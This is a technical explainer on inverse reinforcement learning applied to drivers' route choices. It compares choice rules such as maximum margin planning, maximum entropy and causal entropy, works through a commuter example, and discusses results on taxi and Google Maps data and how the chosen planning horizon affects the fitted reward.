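The transitions specify where each action leads. Mistakes in them can end up in the reward, even on a road map, where the transitions look trivial. Suppose the only bridge in the records is a drawbridge that is up for one crossing in five, delaying the driver by 15 minutes. Drivers will treat the crossing as if it took three extra minutes. If the analyst's map shows the bridge as always open, the fitted reward will include a penalty for bridges equivalent to three minutes of travel time. That reward may predict choices at this bridge quite well but then fail when the city replaces the drawbridge with a fixed one.

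Barnes and colleagues found that their map data marked a road in Spokane as drivable even though flexible posts blocked a stretch of it. A version of their model with a separate reward for every road segment learned a large penalty for the blocked stretch. This improved the routes, but the penalty reflects an error in the map rather than drivers' preferences.

Leaving out a feature that matters causes similar trouble. The 22 Pittsburgh counts don't include traffic lights, and the fitted cost of 1.4 seconds per segment may partly reflect the delay they cause. Suppose it reflects only that delay, with a light at one junction in ten and each light delaying drivers by 14 seconds. The model would then overstate the cost of a 60-segment suburban route without lights by 84 seconds, and understate the cost of a 20-segment downtown route with a light at every second junction by 112 seconds.

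An analyst can look for such stand-ins by fitting the weights separately in two districts. A weight that differs a lot between them may also reflect something other than its own feature. In a related test, Barnes and colleagues found that rewards trained in one region of the world did worse in others. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but omitted features could also cause it if their relationship to the included features varies by region.

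More features reduce this risk but require more data. Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features, γ the discount factor, ε the acceptable shortfall from the expert's performance, and δ the acceptable chance of missing that target. The number of states doesn't appear. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, however, and a very cautious one. With 22 features, a shortfall of 5% of the largest possible total reward and 95% confidence, it asks for about 119,000 demonstrations. The grid experiment had 64 features and needed only a few.

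The destination is an *absorbing state*, where the trip ends and negative rewards stop accumulating. Barnes and colleagues keep every reward at or below zero, because if driving round some block earned a net reward, the modelled driver would circle it forever.

An exact endpoint can be too specific a goal. A driver going to the hospital may circle for a parking space, and if the analyst takes the final parking spot as the goal, the circling looks like a preference for odd routes. A single endpoint can also omit a stop the driver intended to make. If a parent drops a child at school on the way to work and the model's only goal is the office, the analyst can explain the detour only through road features. The analyst can fix this by splitting the trip at the school, or by adding to the state whether the child is still in the car, which doubles the number of states. A common sign of a wrong goal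 is a route that remains far from optimal under any plausible weights.

Ziebart's team used a time threshold to decide where one taxi trip ended and the next began. This is a reasonable way to process so many traces, but a long enough traffic jam could split one trip in two and add a false destination.

### Is the reward the shorter description?

Ng and Russell claim that the reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task, and they make this sound like a finding. Abbeel and Ng are more careful and call it a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. Whether the claim is true depends on the task and how the analyst describes it.

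The algorithm worked well in a highway simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm used 15 features describing the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. The learned driving resembled the demonstration in all five styles, although the researchers judged this by eye and chose each policy by inspection. A few weights were enough to distinguish very different drivers because the simulator and the planner supplied everything else needed to produce the driving.

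A reward function can be longer than the policy it explains. For example, a bus driver's policy is to follow route 12, which fits on a timetable. No reward based only on road types and speed limits is likely to make exactly that route optimal, so the analyst would need to set separate rewards for many individual streets. Those rewards would not help the analyst predict what the driver would do on route 13.

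The length of a reward function also depends on how the state is described. If the state lists the type of each turn, the function can represent a dislike of left turns with one weight. If the state is a camera image, the function first has to detect a left turn, which could take a neural network as large as one that predicts the steering directly.

A reward can also transfer to new destinations but not to new streets. The largest reward model in the Google Maps study had 360 million parameters, because it gave every turn in the network its own adjustment. It works for any destination and is far smaller than a policy table for a network of 200 million segments. But an adjustment learned for a street in Nottingham doesn't help estimate the reward for a street in a city outside the training data. The study's linear model, with 3,900 parameters, can assign rewards to new streets, though they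 may be wrong.

Bagnell thinks cost functions generalise more broadly than policies, and he recommends learning policies directly only when planning takes too much computation. But in his own experience with robots, the code that turned sensor readings into costs needed more changes and engineering effort than any other part of autonomous navigation. Engineers had to update it when the robot got a new sensor or the planner began to enlarge obstacles. A cost learned for one combination of sensors and planner may therefore be wrong for another, even if the robot's task is the same.

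A more basic problem is that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this ambiguity fundamental in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose every fast road in the records also has three lanes. A reward based on speed and one based on the number of lanes would both explain the drivers' preference and make the same predictions in that city, but their predictions would differ in a city with fast two-lane roads. More trips in the first city wouldn't show which reward is right. The analyst needs records from a place where speed and lanes vary separately, or a good reason to believe one explanation over the other.

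### When nobody has the map

All of this assumes that the analyst knows where each action leads. That is realistic for streets, but much less so for a robot handling soft objects or a pedestrian in a crowd. If the analyst has to learn the transitions, much of the saving can disappear. A full table of transition probabilities has S² × A entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, which makes it as large as the policy table the reward was supposed to replace.

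In practice the problem is usually less severe. Most actions lead to only a few nearby states, and the analyst can learn these effects from physics or from other agents, even if those agents had different goals. But demonstrations from a competent agent are a poor source of this information, because they show only the results of the actions it chose. A record of good drivers contains very little about what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast. The planner's main advantage over direct imitation is that it can predict behavior in states the agent never visited, but when the analyst relies on such demonstrations, those predictions depend on guesses about the actions nobody took.

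Some methods use sampling to avoid building a transition model. Arora and Doshi describe *relative entropy IRL*, which runs a baseline policy in the environment, records the resulting sequences, and reweights them to correct for having sampled from a different policy. *Guided cost learning* improves the baseline as the reward estimate improves, so more of the sampled sequences have a high estimated reward. Both methods need access to the environment instead of a transition model.

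In *Learning Robust Rewards With Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine (2018) write that IRL has proven "exceptionally difficult to apply" to large problems with unknown dynamics. They report that their method recovers rewards that still work after the dynamics change, and they used those rewards to train new policies in the changed environments. This helps an engineer whose robot can practise after a change, but an analyst forecasting a driver's first trip after a bridge closes can't have the driver practise. The analyst would need a simulator of the altered roads, and building one again requires knowing the transitions.

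## Choosing a rule for how the agent picks, and fitting its reward

With the map, the features and the destination settled, the analyst still can't fit the reward without assuming how the driver turns costs into choices. A planner that always takes the cheapest route makes the same prediction every day, but real drivers vary. Take a commuter with three ways to the office:

| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Share of mornings |
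|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 0 | 60% |
| Back streets | 8 | 2 | 30% |
| Ring road | 12 | 1 | 10% |

If this driver always minimised a weighted sum of minutes and left turns, all three routes would have to tie for the lowest sum. They tie only if both weights are zero, and then every route in the city is equally good.

A *choice rule* is an assumption about how the agent chooses among options based on their values, including how it makes mistakes. Fitting the same record with different rules can give different weights, and the rules can lead to different forecasts even when the weights are the same.

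### Making the recorded route win by a margin

Maximum margin planning treats the recorded route as the right answer and every other route as a wrong one. It looks for weights w such that, for every alternative,

w · f(recorded) ≤ w · f(alternative) − margin(alternative)

Here f is a route's list of feature counts, so w · f is its total cost. The margin is larger for alternatives that share less with the recorded route, so the total cost of a detour round one block has to be only slightly higher than that of the recorded route. When no weights satisfy every inequality, the method minimises the total violation plus a penalty on large weights.

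There are too many alternatives to check one by one, but the analyst only needs the best-scoring one, which a planner can find. Bagnell explains how this works in LEARCH ("learning to search"), an algorithm for off-road robots. It starts with the same cost everywhere, so the planner's first route is a straight line to the goal. Suppose that line crosses 10 cells of bushes, while the human driver went around them through 14 cells of grass. LEARCH labels the features of the bush cells +1, because only the planner's route crosses them, and the features of the grass cells −1. Cells on both routes get no label. A supervised learner then fits a function that predicts the labels from the features, and the algorithm adds a multiple of that function to the logarithm of the cost.

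With a multiple of 0.5 and a perfect fit, the cost of a bush cell rises from 1 to 1.65 and the cost of a grass cell falls to 0.61. The straight line now costs 16.5 and the detour 8.5, so the next plan takes the detour, as the driver did. Before it plans, the algorithm lowers the cost of cells away from the recorded route, so that the recorded route is chosen only if it was cheaper than the others by a margin. Updating the logarithm of each cost keeps the cost positive.

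This rule ignores most of the information in how often the commuter takes each route. If the margin is 1 for any wrong route and there is no penalty on large weights, the best fit subtracts 1/6 from the reward for each minute and 2/3 for each left turn, so a left turn counts as much as four minutes. The main road's reward is then exactly 1 higher than that of either other route, and the model predicts it every morning. The weights would be the same for any driver who took the main road on more than half of mornings and the other two at least occasionally, whether the main road's share was 60% or 95%.

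Monfort (2017), in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, objects that margin planning assumes optimal behaviour under a single function. Bagnell describes it as agnostic about whether the teacher optimises anything, because it is fitted only to match the teacher's route. Both have a point, since the method can be fitted to inconsistent data but its forecasts cannot express the inconsistency. Its practical advantage is that it needs only an ordinary planner, whereas the probabilistic rules require a sum over all possible routes.

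### Mistakes at each turn

The simplest way to get probabilities is to apply them to one decision at a time:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( Q*(s, a) )

Q*(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally. On a road map, it is minus the lowest cost of reaching the destination if the driver takes that turn. If the probability of each turn is proportional to exp(Q*), a turn whose Q* is one unit below the best is 37% as likely to be chosen as the best. The modelled driver can make a mistake at every junction, but judges each turn as if no mistakes will follow it.

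Ziebart and colleagues tested this rule against their own and gave an example of where the two differ. Suppose three routes from A to B are equally good, and two of them share a first turn. Both first turns have the same Q*, so each gets 50% of the drivers. Those who take the shared turn split evenly again at the next junction, so the three routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The shares may differ on the trip from B back to A, because the routes may branch in a different order.

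The rule can even make the worst route the most likely. Adding 0.1 to the cost of the route that has a first turn to itself still leaves it with a probability of 47.5%, while the two better routes get about 26% each. Ziebart and colleagues call this *label bias*. Routes compete only with others that pass through the same junction, so a route loses probability every time it passes a good alternative.

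### Mistakes over whole routes

Their own rule gives each complete route ζ a probability that depends only on its total reward:

P(ζ) = exp( θ · f(ζ) ) / Z

θ is the list of reward weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Three equally good routes get 1/3 each, however they branch. The shared first turn gets 2/3.

The formula comes from the *principle of maximum entropy*. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Many distributions over routes have the same average feature counts as the recorded trips, but some favour particular routes without any basis in the features. Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy avoids adding such preferences and gives the exponential formula.

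Under this rule, how often the commuter picks a worse route depends on the difference in total reward between routes. An extra minute lowers a route's probability by the same proportion on a ten-minute trip as on an hour-long one, which is probably too strict, since few people notice one minute in sixty. Doubling all the commuter's weights would change the forecast from 60/30/10 to about 78/20/2, so the weights reflect how consistent the commuter is as well as what the commuter cares about.

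Ziebart and colleagues treat 1/3 each as obviously right, and it seems to be for three separate roads. It is less obvious if the two routes that share a first turn differ only in which side of a small square they go round. Most people would call those two a single route with a trivial variation, and would expect something close to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The path rule still gives the pair a total of 2/3, and if the map showed a third way past the square, the three variations would get 3/4. The path rule should suit drivers who compare whole routes, and the action rule should suit drivers who decide as they go, so the choice of rule depends partly on how people make these decisions.

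### When an action can turn out in different ways

Each turn on a road map has only one possible outcome. When chance affects an action's outcome, the path rule needs an adjustment, and the adjustment in the 2008 paper has an odd consequence.

Suppose one option pays a reward of 1 for certain and another pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that cares about average reward has no reason to prefer either. The 2008 approximation multiplies each path's exponential weight by the probability of its random outcomes. The sure option therefore has a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the gamble has a weight of ½e² + ½e⁰ = 4.19, so the model picks the gamble 61% of the time. With rewards ten times larger, it picks the gamble 99.99% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues state that the approximation assumes randomness in the transitions has a limited effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a taxi driver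 choosing a route but not for an agent deciding whether to take a risk.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a related problem with ordinary entropy. The entropy of a whole sequence includes the randomness of both outcomes and choices, so a model that maximises it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. An agent that maximised average reward plus this entropy would take the gamble 67% of the time.

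Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, proposed a different quantity. *Causal entropy* counts only the randomness of each choice, given what the agent knows when it makes that choice. Maximising it while matching the average feature counts leads to three formulas:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

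r is the reward for the step, γ the discount factor, and E an average over the states the action may lead to. V is a "soft" maximum. Two options worth 5 each give a V of 5.69, while options worth 5 and 0 give 5.007. In the gamble, Q is 1 for both options, so each gets 50%.

These formulas resemble the action rule, but they replace the value of behaving optimally from now on with the value of continuing to choose in the same imperfect way. This change removes label bias. With the three equal routes, V after the shared turn is higher by log 2, or 0.69, which doubles that turn's weight and gives it a probability of 2/3. On a road map without discounting, the causal entropy rule and the path rule always give the same probabilities.

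### Mistakes or hidden reasons

Rust's dynamic logit model, which he used to study Harold Zurcher's engine replacements, leads to the same formulas by a different argument. It assumes the agent makes no mistakes. Before each decision, every available action gets a random bonus or penalty that the agent can see and the analyst can't. For example, replacing an engine may be easier one week because a mechanic happens to be free. The agent then picks the action with the highest total value, including this bonus or penalty.

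Suppose these shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with the standard spread and a mean of zero. This distribution is a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The chance that an action has the highest value once its shock is added is then exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all available actions. The expected value of the best option, including its shock, is log Σ exp Q. These are the formulas for P and V above, so the two models assign the same probability to every sequence of choices. This equivalence justifies the connection Bagnell draws between the 2010 method and Rust's work.

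Gleave and Toyer interpret the randomness as mistakes, while in Rust's model it comes from good reasons that the analyst didn't record. Both interpretations give the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices can settle which is right. The difference doesn't matter for forecasting, but it matters a great deal for a machine that takes over Zurcher's job. The machine should leave out his mistakes, but it would do worse than him if it ignored good reasons such as the free mechanic.

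The shocks also have to be independent from one decision to the next. If the commuter avoids the back streets every day because of a feud with a neighbour, the same hidden reason affects every choice, and a model that draws new shocks each morning will keep predicting a route the commuter never takes. The analyst would have to add a feature for the feud or fit that commuter separately.

### Fitting the weights step by step

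The standard way to fit the path rule or the causal entropy rule is to choose the weights that give the recorded trips the highest probability. The direction in which to change them has a simple form:

gradient = average feature counts in the record − average feature counts the model expects

If the model predicts more left turns on average than the driver makes, the analyst lowers the reward for left turns. LEARCH is similar, but it compares the driver's route with the single best route instead of an average over all routes.

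The difficult part is computing the expected counts. Fifty junctions with two options each allow about a quadrillion routes, which is too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the counts by working backwards and then forwards through the network. The steps below are for a trip with a known destination, on a map where each turn has one outcome.

1. Guess the weights and compute the reward for every turn.
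2. Run the *backward pass*. Set Z to 1 at the destination and 0 everywhere else. For every other segment, multiply the exponential of each available turn's reward by the Z of the segment it leads to, add up the results, and make the sum the segment's new Z. After enough rounds, Z(s) is the total weight of all routes from s to the destination.
3. Compute the action probabilities. The probability of a turn is its own contribution to Z(s), divided by Z(s).
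4. Run the *forward pass*. Put a probability of 1 on the origin and push it through the network according to the action probabilities, adding up the expected number of visits to each segment.
5. Multiply the expected visits by the features to get the expected counts. Subtract these from the recorded counts, move the weights a small distance in that direction, and repeat.

The backward pass runs from the destination to the origin, so it assumes a driver who plans the whole trip rather than a few steps ahead. When outcomes are random, the forward pass has to split each action's probability among the states that action may lead to, and the backward pass has to average over those states. The 2008 algorithm averages Z, while the causal version averages log Z, which accounts for the gap between 61% and 50% in the gamble.

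On a map without random outcomes, the log probability of the record has no peaks lower than the highest one, so repeatedly making small changes to the weights that increase it leads to the best fit. Ziebart and colleagues warn that under the action rule, the log probability can have several peaks, in which case the result may depend on the starting weights. Gleave and Toyer show that the same procedure can fit a neural network reward instead of a weighted sum. The procedure then uses the sensitivity of the reward to each of the network's parameters in place of the feature counts, but a single peak is no longer guaranteed.

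The sum over routes can grow without limit even when every reward is negative. If each segment offers two onward moves, each with a reward of −0.5, the number of routes doubles with every step while the weight of each shrinks to 61% of its previous value, so the total grows by 21% a step. Loops allow routes of any length, so the sum here stays finite only if each move has a reward below −log 2, about −0.69. On long trips the exponentials can also become too large or too small for a computer to store, so programmers work with logarithms instead.

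A feature that never occurs in the record causes another problem. If no recorded trip uses a toll road, the fitted toll penalty keeps growing, because no finite penalty makes the expected count of toll roads exactly zero. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the recorded counts amounts to penalizing large weights, which stops this growth. They used an algorithm with a similar effect.

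Fitting a reward on a large network takes a lot of computation because every update needs another full backward pass over the states. Monfort's SoftStar algorithm is based on A* search, a route-finding method that explores the most promising states first. SoftStar computes an approximate distribution over paths, with a bound on the error. Adversarial methods, which fit a reward by comparing demonstrations with rollouts, avoid the full backward pass.

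### The commuter's weights

The commuter's record averages 9.6 minutes and 0.7 left turns per trip. With the penalties for minutes and left turns both at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 1/3, so its average is 10 minutes and 1 left turn. Both numbers are too high, so both penalties have to rise. A step of half the gradient sets them to 0.20 per minute and 0.15 per left turn. The model now gives the three routes probabilities of 37%, 41% and 22%, and its average is 9.61 minutes and 1.04 left turns. The minutes are almost right, so the next step mostly raises the penalty for left turns.

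The process settles at penalties of 0.482 per minute and 0.828 per left turn, so this driver dislikes a left turn about as much as 1.7 extra minutes of driving. Margin planning gave four minutes from the same mornings because it used only the ranking of the routes.

We can check the result with the backward pass. Suppose the main road starts with a left turn out of the driveway, which the counts leave out, while the other two routes start with a right turn and separate later. The main road has a weight of exp(−4.82) = 0.0081, the back streets 0.0040 and the ring road 0.0013. Turning right therefore has a weight of 0.0054 and accounts for 40% of trips. At the next junction, three quarters of those trips take the back streets, which is 30% of all trips.

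One morning, roadworks add 3 minutes to the main road, so the analyst changes its travel time from 10 to 13 minutes and keeps the weights the same. The forecast becomes 26% for the main road, 55% for the back streets and 18% for the ring road. A table of past frequencies still gives 60%, 30% and 10%, because it doesn't relate the commuter's habits to travel time. The margin-planning weights still predict the main road every time, because under those weights its advantage over the back streets is six minutes.

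This exercise shows how the reward carries over to a new situation, but it can't show that the forecast is right. Only two of the three shares are independent, so two weights can fit them perfectly, and the match is no evidence for the rule. The forecast also assumes that the driver knows about the roadworks and dislikes waiting there as much as driving. It keeps the ratio between the other two routes at 3 to 1 whatever happens to the main road, but that ratio would change for a driver who uses the ring road mainly as a substitute for the main road.

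The weights are uncertain too. With 100 mornings of data, the turn penalty of 1.7 minutes would have a standard error of about 0.3 minutes. *Bayesian IRL* accounts for this by computing a probability for every possible reward instead of a single best estimate. Gleave and Toyer say it is hard to scale and has so far worked only in relatively simple environments.

### How the rules did on the Pittsburgh taxis

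Ziebart and colleagues compared three of the rules on 7,403 withheld trips by their 25 taxi drivers. Causal entropy came later, so they did not test it. On a road map, it would have given the same results as the path rule.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
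| Action rule, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action rule's weights, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path rule did best on every measure, and the team reports that its advantage over the others was statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning any reward at all. An ordinary planner using the action rule's weights raised the share of distance matched by 5.4 points, and the path rule added one more point. Counting whole trips, the path rule matched about 165 more of the 7,403 than that planner did, and about 730 more than the fastest route did.

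The rules differ more when they are scored on the probability they gave the driver's actual route. If the logarithms are natural, the path rule typically gave that route 2.9 times the probability that the action rule did. We would expect this if label bias matters in a dense street network, where possible routes pass very different numbers of junctions. But the team fitted the path rule over a limited set of reasonably good routes, partly to save time and partly to avoid loops, and they don't say whether the action rule had the same limit. If the action rule had to spread some of its probability over absurd routes, part of the gap comes from the set-up rather than the rule.

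Evidence from taxi drivers in one city can't establish how people in general make mistakes. Taxi drivers know the roads unusually well and are paid to compare whole routes, and both conditions favor the path rule.

### A later check of the 2008 algorithm

Thirteen years later, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) reported in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithm only approximates the expected counts that its model implies, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They derived an exact version that also handles demonstrations of different lengths. Padding the shorter demonstrations with a dummy state made the fitting about ten times faster on a 16-square grid and about 100 times faster on a larger one.

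They compared the versions on FrozenLake, a small simulated grid where the agent slips on ice and may fall into a hole. They measured error as the total value lost, across all states, by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a revised version from 2010.

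The exact algorithm's error didn't fall to zero, however many demonstrations it received. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to demonstrations that failed by chance. Even the optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts, and the error disappeared when they kept only the successful ones.

The gamble suggests why. Suppose an agent takes the gamble half the time and wins half of those bets, so the record contains 50% sure rewards, 25% wins and 25% losses. The path model reproduces these shares exactly when all three outcomes have the same reward, so an exact fit implies that the agent is indifferent between winning and losing. This happens because the model treats the result of the coin as something the agent partly chose. Exact computation can't correct an error in the model itself. Fitting the causal entropy rule to the same record correctly implies only that the sure reward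 equals the average of the other two.

Snoswell and colleagues also fitted taxi routes in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. They trained on 13,551 trips and tested on 5,808, with 14 features describing lanes, road type, speed limit and tolls. The exact algorithm again did best. They report that the 2008 algorithm matched roughly a tenth of the share of distance that predicting the shortest route did, about as low as a model with random weights.

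This seems to conflict with the Pittsburgh result, where the original team's model beat the fastest-route baseline by more than six points. The exact algorithm uses the same choice rule and did well, so a result no better than random weights suggests that the fitting failed, not that the rule describes drivers badly. The original team may have avoided the problem by considering only reasonable routes, but neither study tested that. An analyst who fits this model should use an exact algorithm on maps and causal entropy where chance affects outcomes, and should compare the result with the shortest route before trusting the weights.

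### A guarantee about the worst case

Maximum entropy also has a justification that doesn't depend on how drivers think. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about the driver's habits except the average feature counts, and an adversary picks the driver's true behaviour from everything that fits those averages. Gleave and Toyer explain that the maximum entropy forecast then has the lowest expected *log loss*, which is the log probability with its sign reversed. Ziebart, in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, applies the guarantee to decisions in which the agent learns relevant facts as it goes along. Bagnell makes the strong claim that no other forecasting approach with the same information about features can ensure a smaller loss.

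Suppose the analyst recorded only the commuter's travel time, which averaged 9.6 minutes. The maximum entropy forecast is 32% for the main road, 44% for the back streets and 24% for the ring road. Its expected log loss is 1.07 for every pattern of behaviour that averages 9.6 minutes. An analyst who instead guessed 60% for the main road, 30% for the back streets and 10% for the ring road would have an expected loss of 0.90 if the guess was right. But a commuter who took the back streets 60% of the time and the ring road 40% would also average 9.6 minutes, and the same guess would then have an expected loss of 1.64.

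The maximum entropy forecast gives 32% to a route the driver takes on 60% of mornings, but it still has the lowest worst-case loss possible for somebody who knows only the average travel time. Adding left turns to the features reduces the loss to 0.90. Choosing better features helps far more here than the guarantee does, and the guarantee doesn't identify which features to add. A learner that uses other information, such as a count of past routes, can beat the maximum entropy forecast without contradicting the theorem.

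The guarantee also requires that the recorded averages match the true ones, which a few dozen trips can't ensure, and that the model of where each action leads is correct. It covers only log loss, so another method may still predict the right route more often. It also applies only to behaviour that has the recorded averages. The roadworks change the driver's average travel time, so the 26/55/18 forecast for that morning depends entirely on the assumption that the weights stay the same.

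## Choosing how far ahead the modelled agent looks

The backward pass assumes a driver who weighs every road between home and the destination. Real drivers may look only a few streets ahead. The analyst can model this shorter planning horizon by stopping the calculation after a fixed number of steps or by lowering the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. If a closed bridge 50 steps away adds 25 minutes to the trip, the delay counts as about 15 minutes for a driver with γ = 0.99 but only about 8 seconds for a driver with γ = 0.9.

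Assuming the wrong horizon distorts the fitted reward. In the earlier choice between the interstate and the avenue with traffic lights, a driver who looks only at the next road always turns right, even though the left-hand route, which includes eight minutes on the interstate, is five minutes shorter. An analyst who assumes this driver plans the whole trip has to explain the right turns through the reward, for example by counting each interstate minute as more than 1.6 ordinary minutes. The model then wrongly predicts that the driver will choose a ten-minute avenue over eight minutes on the interstate.

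To choose a horizon, the analyst needs to know how far ahead the agent really looks, how far ahead there is time to compute, and how long a horizon the demonstrations can support. A taxi driver might plan 100 turns ahead when the analyst has computing time for only 10 and enough data for only 5.

### What a few demonstrations can support

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a horizon shorter than the agent's own can give a better model when demonstrations are scarce, because a longer horizon allows more policies. Suppose that at each of ten junctions one turn leads to a nicer street than the other, and the analyst knows which. A modelled driver who cares only about the next street always takes the nicer one, so only one policy is possible. A driver who also cares about later streets might take either turn at each junction,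 depending on the rewards further on, so up to 1,024 policies are possible. A few trips aren't enough to distinguish between most of these, so the learner may pick one that fits the record by accident.

Xu and colleagues prove that the set of possible policies never shrinks as γ rises, and that it contains a single policy at γ = 0. They assume that each reward function has one best immediate action in every state, but the second claim also requires that action to be the same under every reward function the learner considers. Otherwise, a reward that favours each habitual turn can make any habit optimal even at γ = 0, and a short horizon doesn't rule anything out. The argument is more plausible for a reward built from a few features, because such a reward can't favour every turn separately.

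Their main theorem puts a ceiling on how much reward the learned policy loses compared with the expert's:

loss ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ̂)² · √( log( |S||Π| / 2δ ) / 2N ) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ( (1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂) )

γ₀ is the agent's true discount factor, γ̂ is the one used in learning, and R_max is the largest possible reward for one step. |S| is the number of states, |Π| the number of policies possible at γ̂, N the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, and δ the accepted chance that the ceiling fails. The part with the square root is the error from limited data. The rest is the error from looking less far ahead than the agent does. The numbers below are for a true discount factor of 0.99.

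| γ̂ | Multiplier on the square root | Price of the shorter horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20,000 R_max | 0 |
| 0.98 | 5,000 R_max | 50 R_max |
| 0.9 | 200 R_max | 90 R_max |
| 0.5 | 8 R_max | 98 R_max |

No policy can lose more than 100 R_max, because each step's reward lies between 0 and R_max. Lowering γ̂ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the data error count 100 times less towards the ceiling on loss, but the shorter horizon adds 90 R_max to that ceiling. On a grid with 100 cells, at 95% confidence, the ceiling drops below 100 R_max only with about 1,400 demonstrated pairs at γ̂ = 0.9, or 138,000 at γ̂ = 0.99, even if only one policy is possible. With 1,400 pairs, each cell appears 14 times on average, so the analyst could look up what the expert did.

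An upper bound this loose illustrates why a middle horizon might be best, but it can't identify that horizon or prove that shortening helps, because reducing an upper bound on the loss doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. The proof also has a gap. The data error shrinks as N grows in the theorem but grows with √N in the paper's appendix, and the appendix version is the one that follows from the paper's stated assumptions. An upper bound that rises with more data would be useless, so the case for shorter horizons rests on the experiments.

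### Tests on small grids

Xu and colleagues built four simulated tasks on grids of 100 or 225 cells, with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move. In two tasks the agent headed for a few goal cells, and in the other two the reward depended on coloured objects. The true discount factor was 0.99. They generated ten random grids per task, fitted rewards with a version of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and counted the cells where the learned policy's action differed from the expert's.

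They picked the discount factor γ̂ by *cross-validation*. They set aside 20% of the demonstrated state-action pairs and drew 20 candidate values at random between 0 and 0.99. For each candidate they fitted a reward to the other 80% of the pairs, and they kept the candidate that led to the fewest wrong actions on the withheld pairs. On all four tasks, the chosen values led to fewer wrong actions than the true discount factor of 0.99. They also did almost as well as values picked by checking against the expert in every cell.

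The best discount factor was high with the fewest demonstrations, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again. The theorem predicts only the rise. Xu and colleagues attribute the high starting values to a long horizon letting the learner extrapolate from what the expert did to nearby unseen cells. Their formula doesn't include this benefit. An analyst with very few demonstrations therefore can't assume that a short horizon is safer.

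Some design choices probably favoured short horizons. The team removed the original algorithm's penalty on large rewards, so the tests don't show whether shortening the horizon still helps when something else already limits overfitting. In a second set of tests, with maximum entropy IRL and a true horizon of 20 steps, they generated new demonstrations for each horizon while keeping the total number of steps constant. A hundred steps gave five demonstrations at a horizon of 20 but twenty at a horizon of 5, each from a random starting cell. The data were therefore more varied at short horizons, but an analyst with a fixed set of recorded trips can't add variety this way.

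### Random choices for part of the trip

On a large road network, computing time limits the horizon long before data does. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* introduced *receding horizon inverse planning* to reduce this computing time. An ordinary route finder first computes the best path to the destination from every road segment. Starting from the values of those paths, the algorithm runs only H steps of the backward pass. The modelled driver chooses turns at random for H steps, with better turns more likely, and follows the best path for the rest of the trip.

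Setting H = 0 gives maximum margin planning if the reward includes the margin. H = 1 gives the action rule, and with no limit on H the method becomes maximum entropy over paths. A small H can be enough to remove label bias. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share a first turn, H = 2 gives that turn a probability of two thirds if the two routes separate at the next segment.

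Even at H = 0, the modelled driver finds the best path all the way to the goal, so H does not measure short-sightedness. James MacGlashan and Michael Littman's earlier receding-horizon method modelled short-sightedness by assuming zero reward beyond the horizon. That works poorly when the only purpose of a trip is to reach a distant place. A low discount factor causes the same problem. If every step costs 1 and γ = 0.9, a 50-step trip has a discounted cost of 9.95 and driving in circles forever has a cost of 10, so the modelled driver gains almost nothing by arriving.

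The researchers compared the methods on 360,000 withheld trips in nine metropolitan areas. They tried horizons of 2, 10 and 100 steps. The table shows the share of driving trips on which the best path under the learned reward matched the driver's route exactly.

| Model of the driver | Linear reward | Neural network | Neural network plus a value for each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best path only (H = 0) | 42.4% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
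| Action rule (H = 1) | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| Maximum entropy (no limit) | 45.2% | 45.4% | 50.1% |

The fastest route matched 40.3% of trips, or 42.7% with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Most of the improvement has little to do with the horizon. Replacing the linear reward with the richest one adds 4.8 points to the receding-horizon result. With the richest reward, allowing mistakes at a single turn adds 3.1 points over the best path alone, and a longer horizon adds only 0.4 more. The advantage over maximum entropy is about 0.2 points (p = 0.051). For mopeds and scooters, the advantage over the next-best method is also about 0.2 points (p = 0.122).

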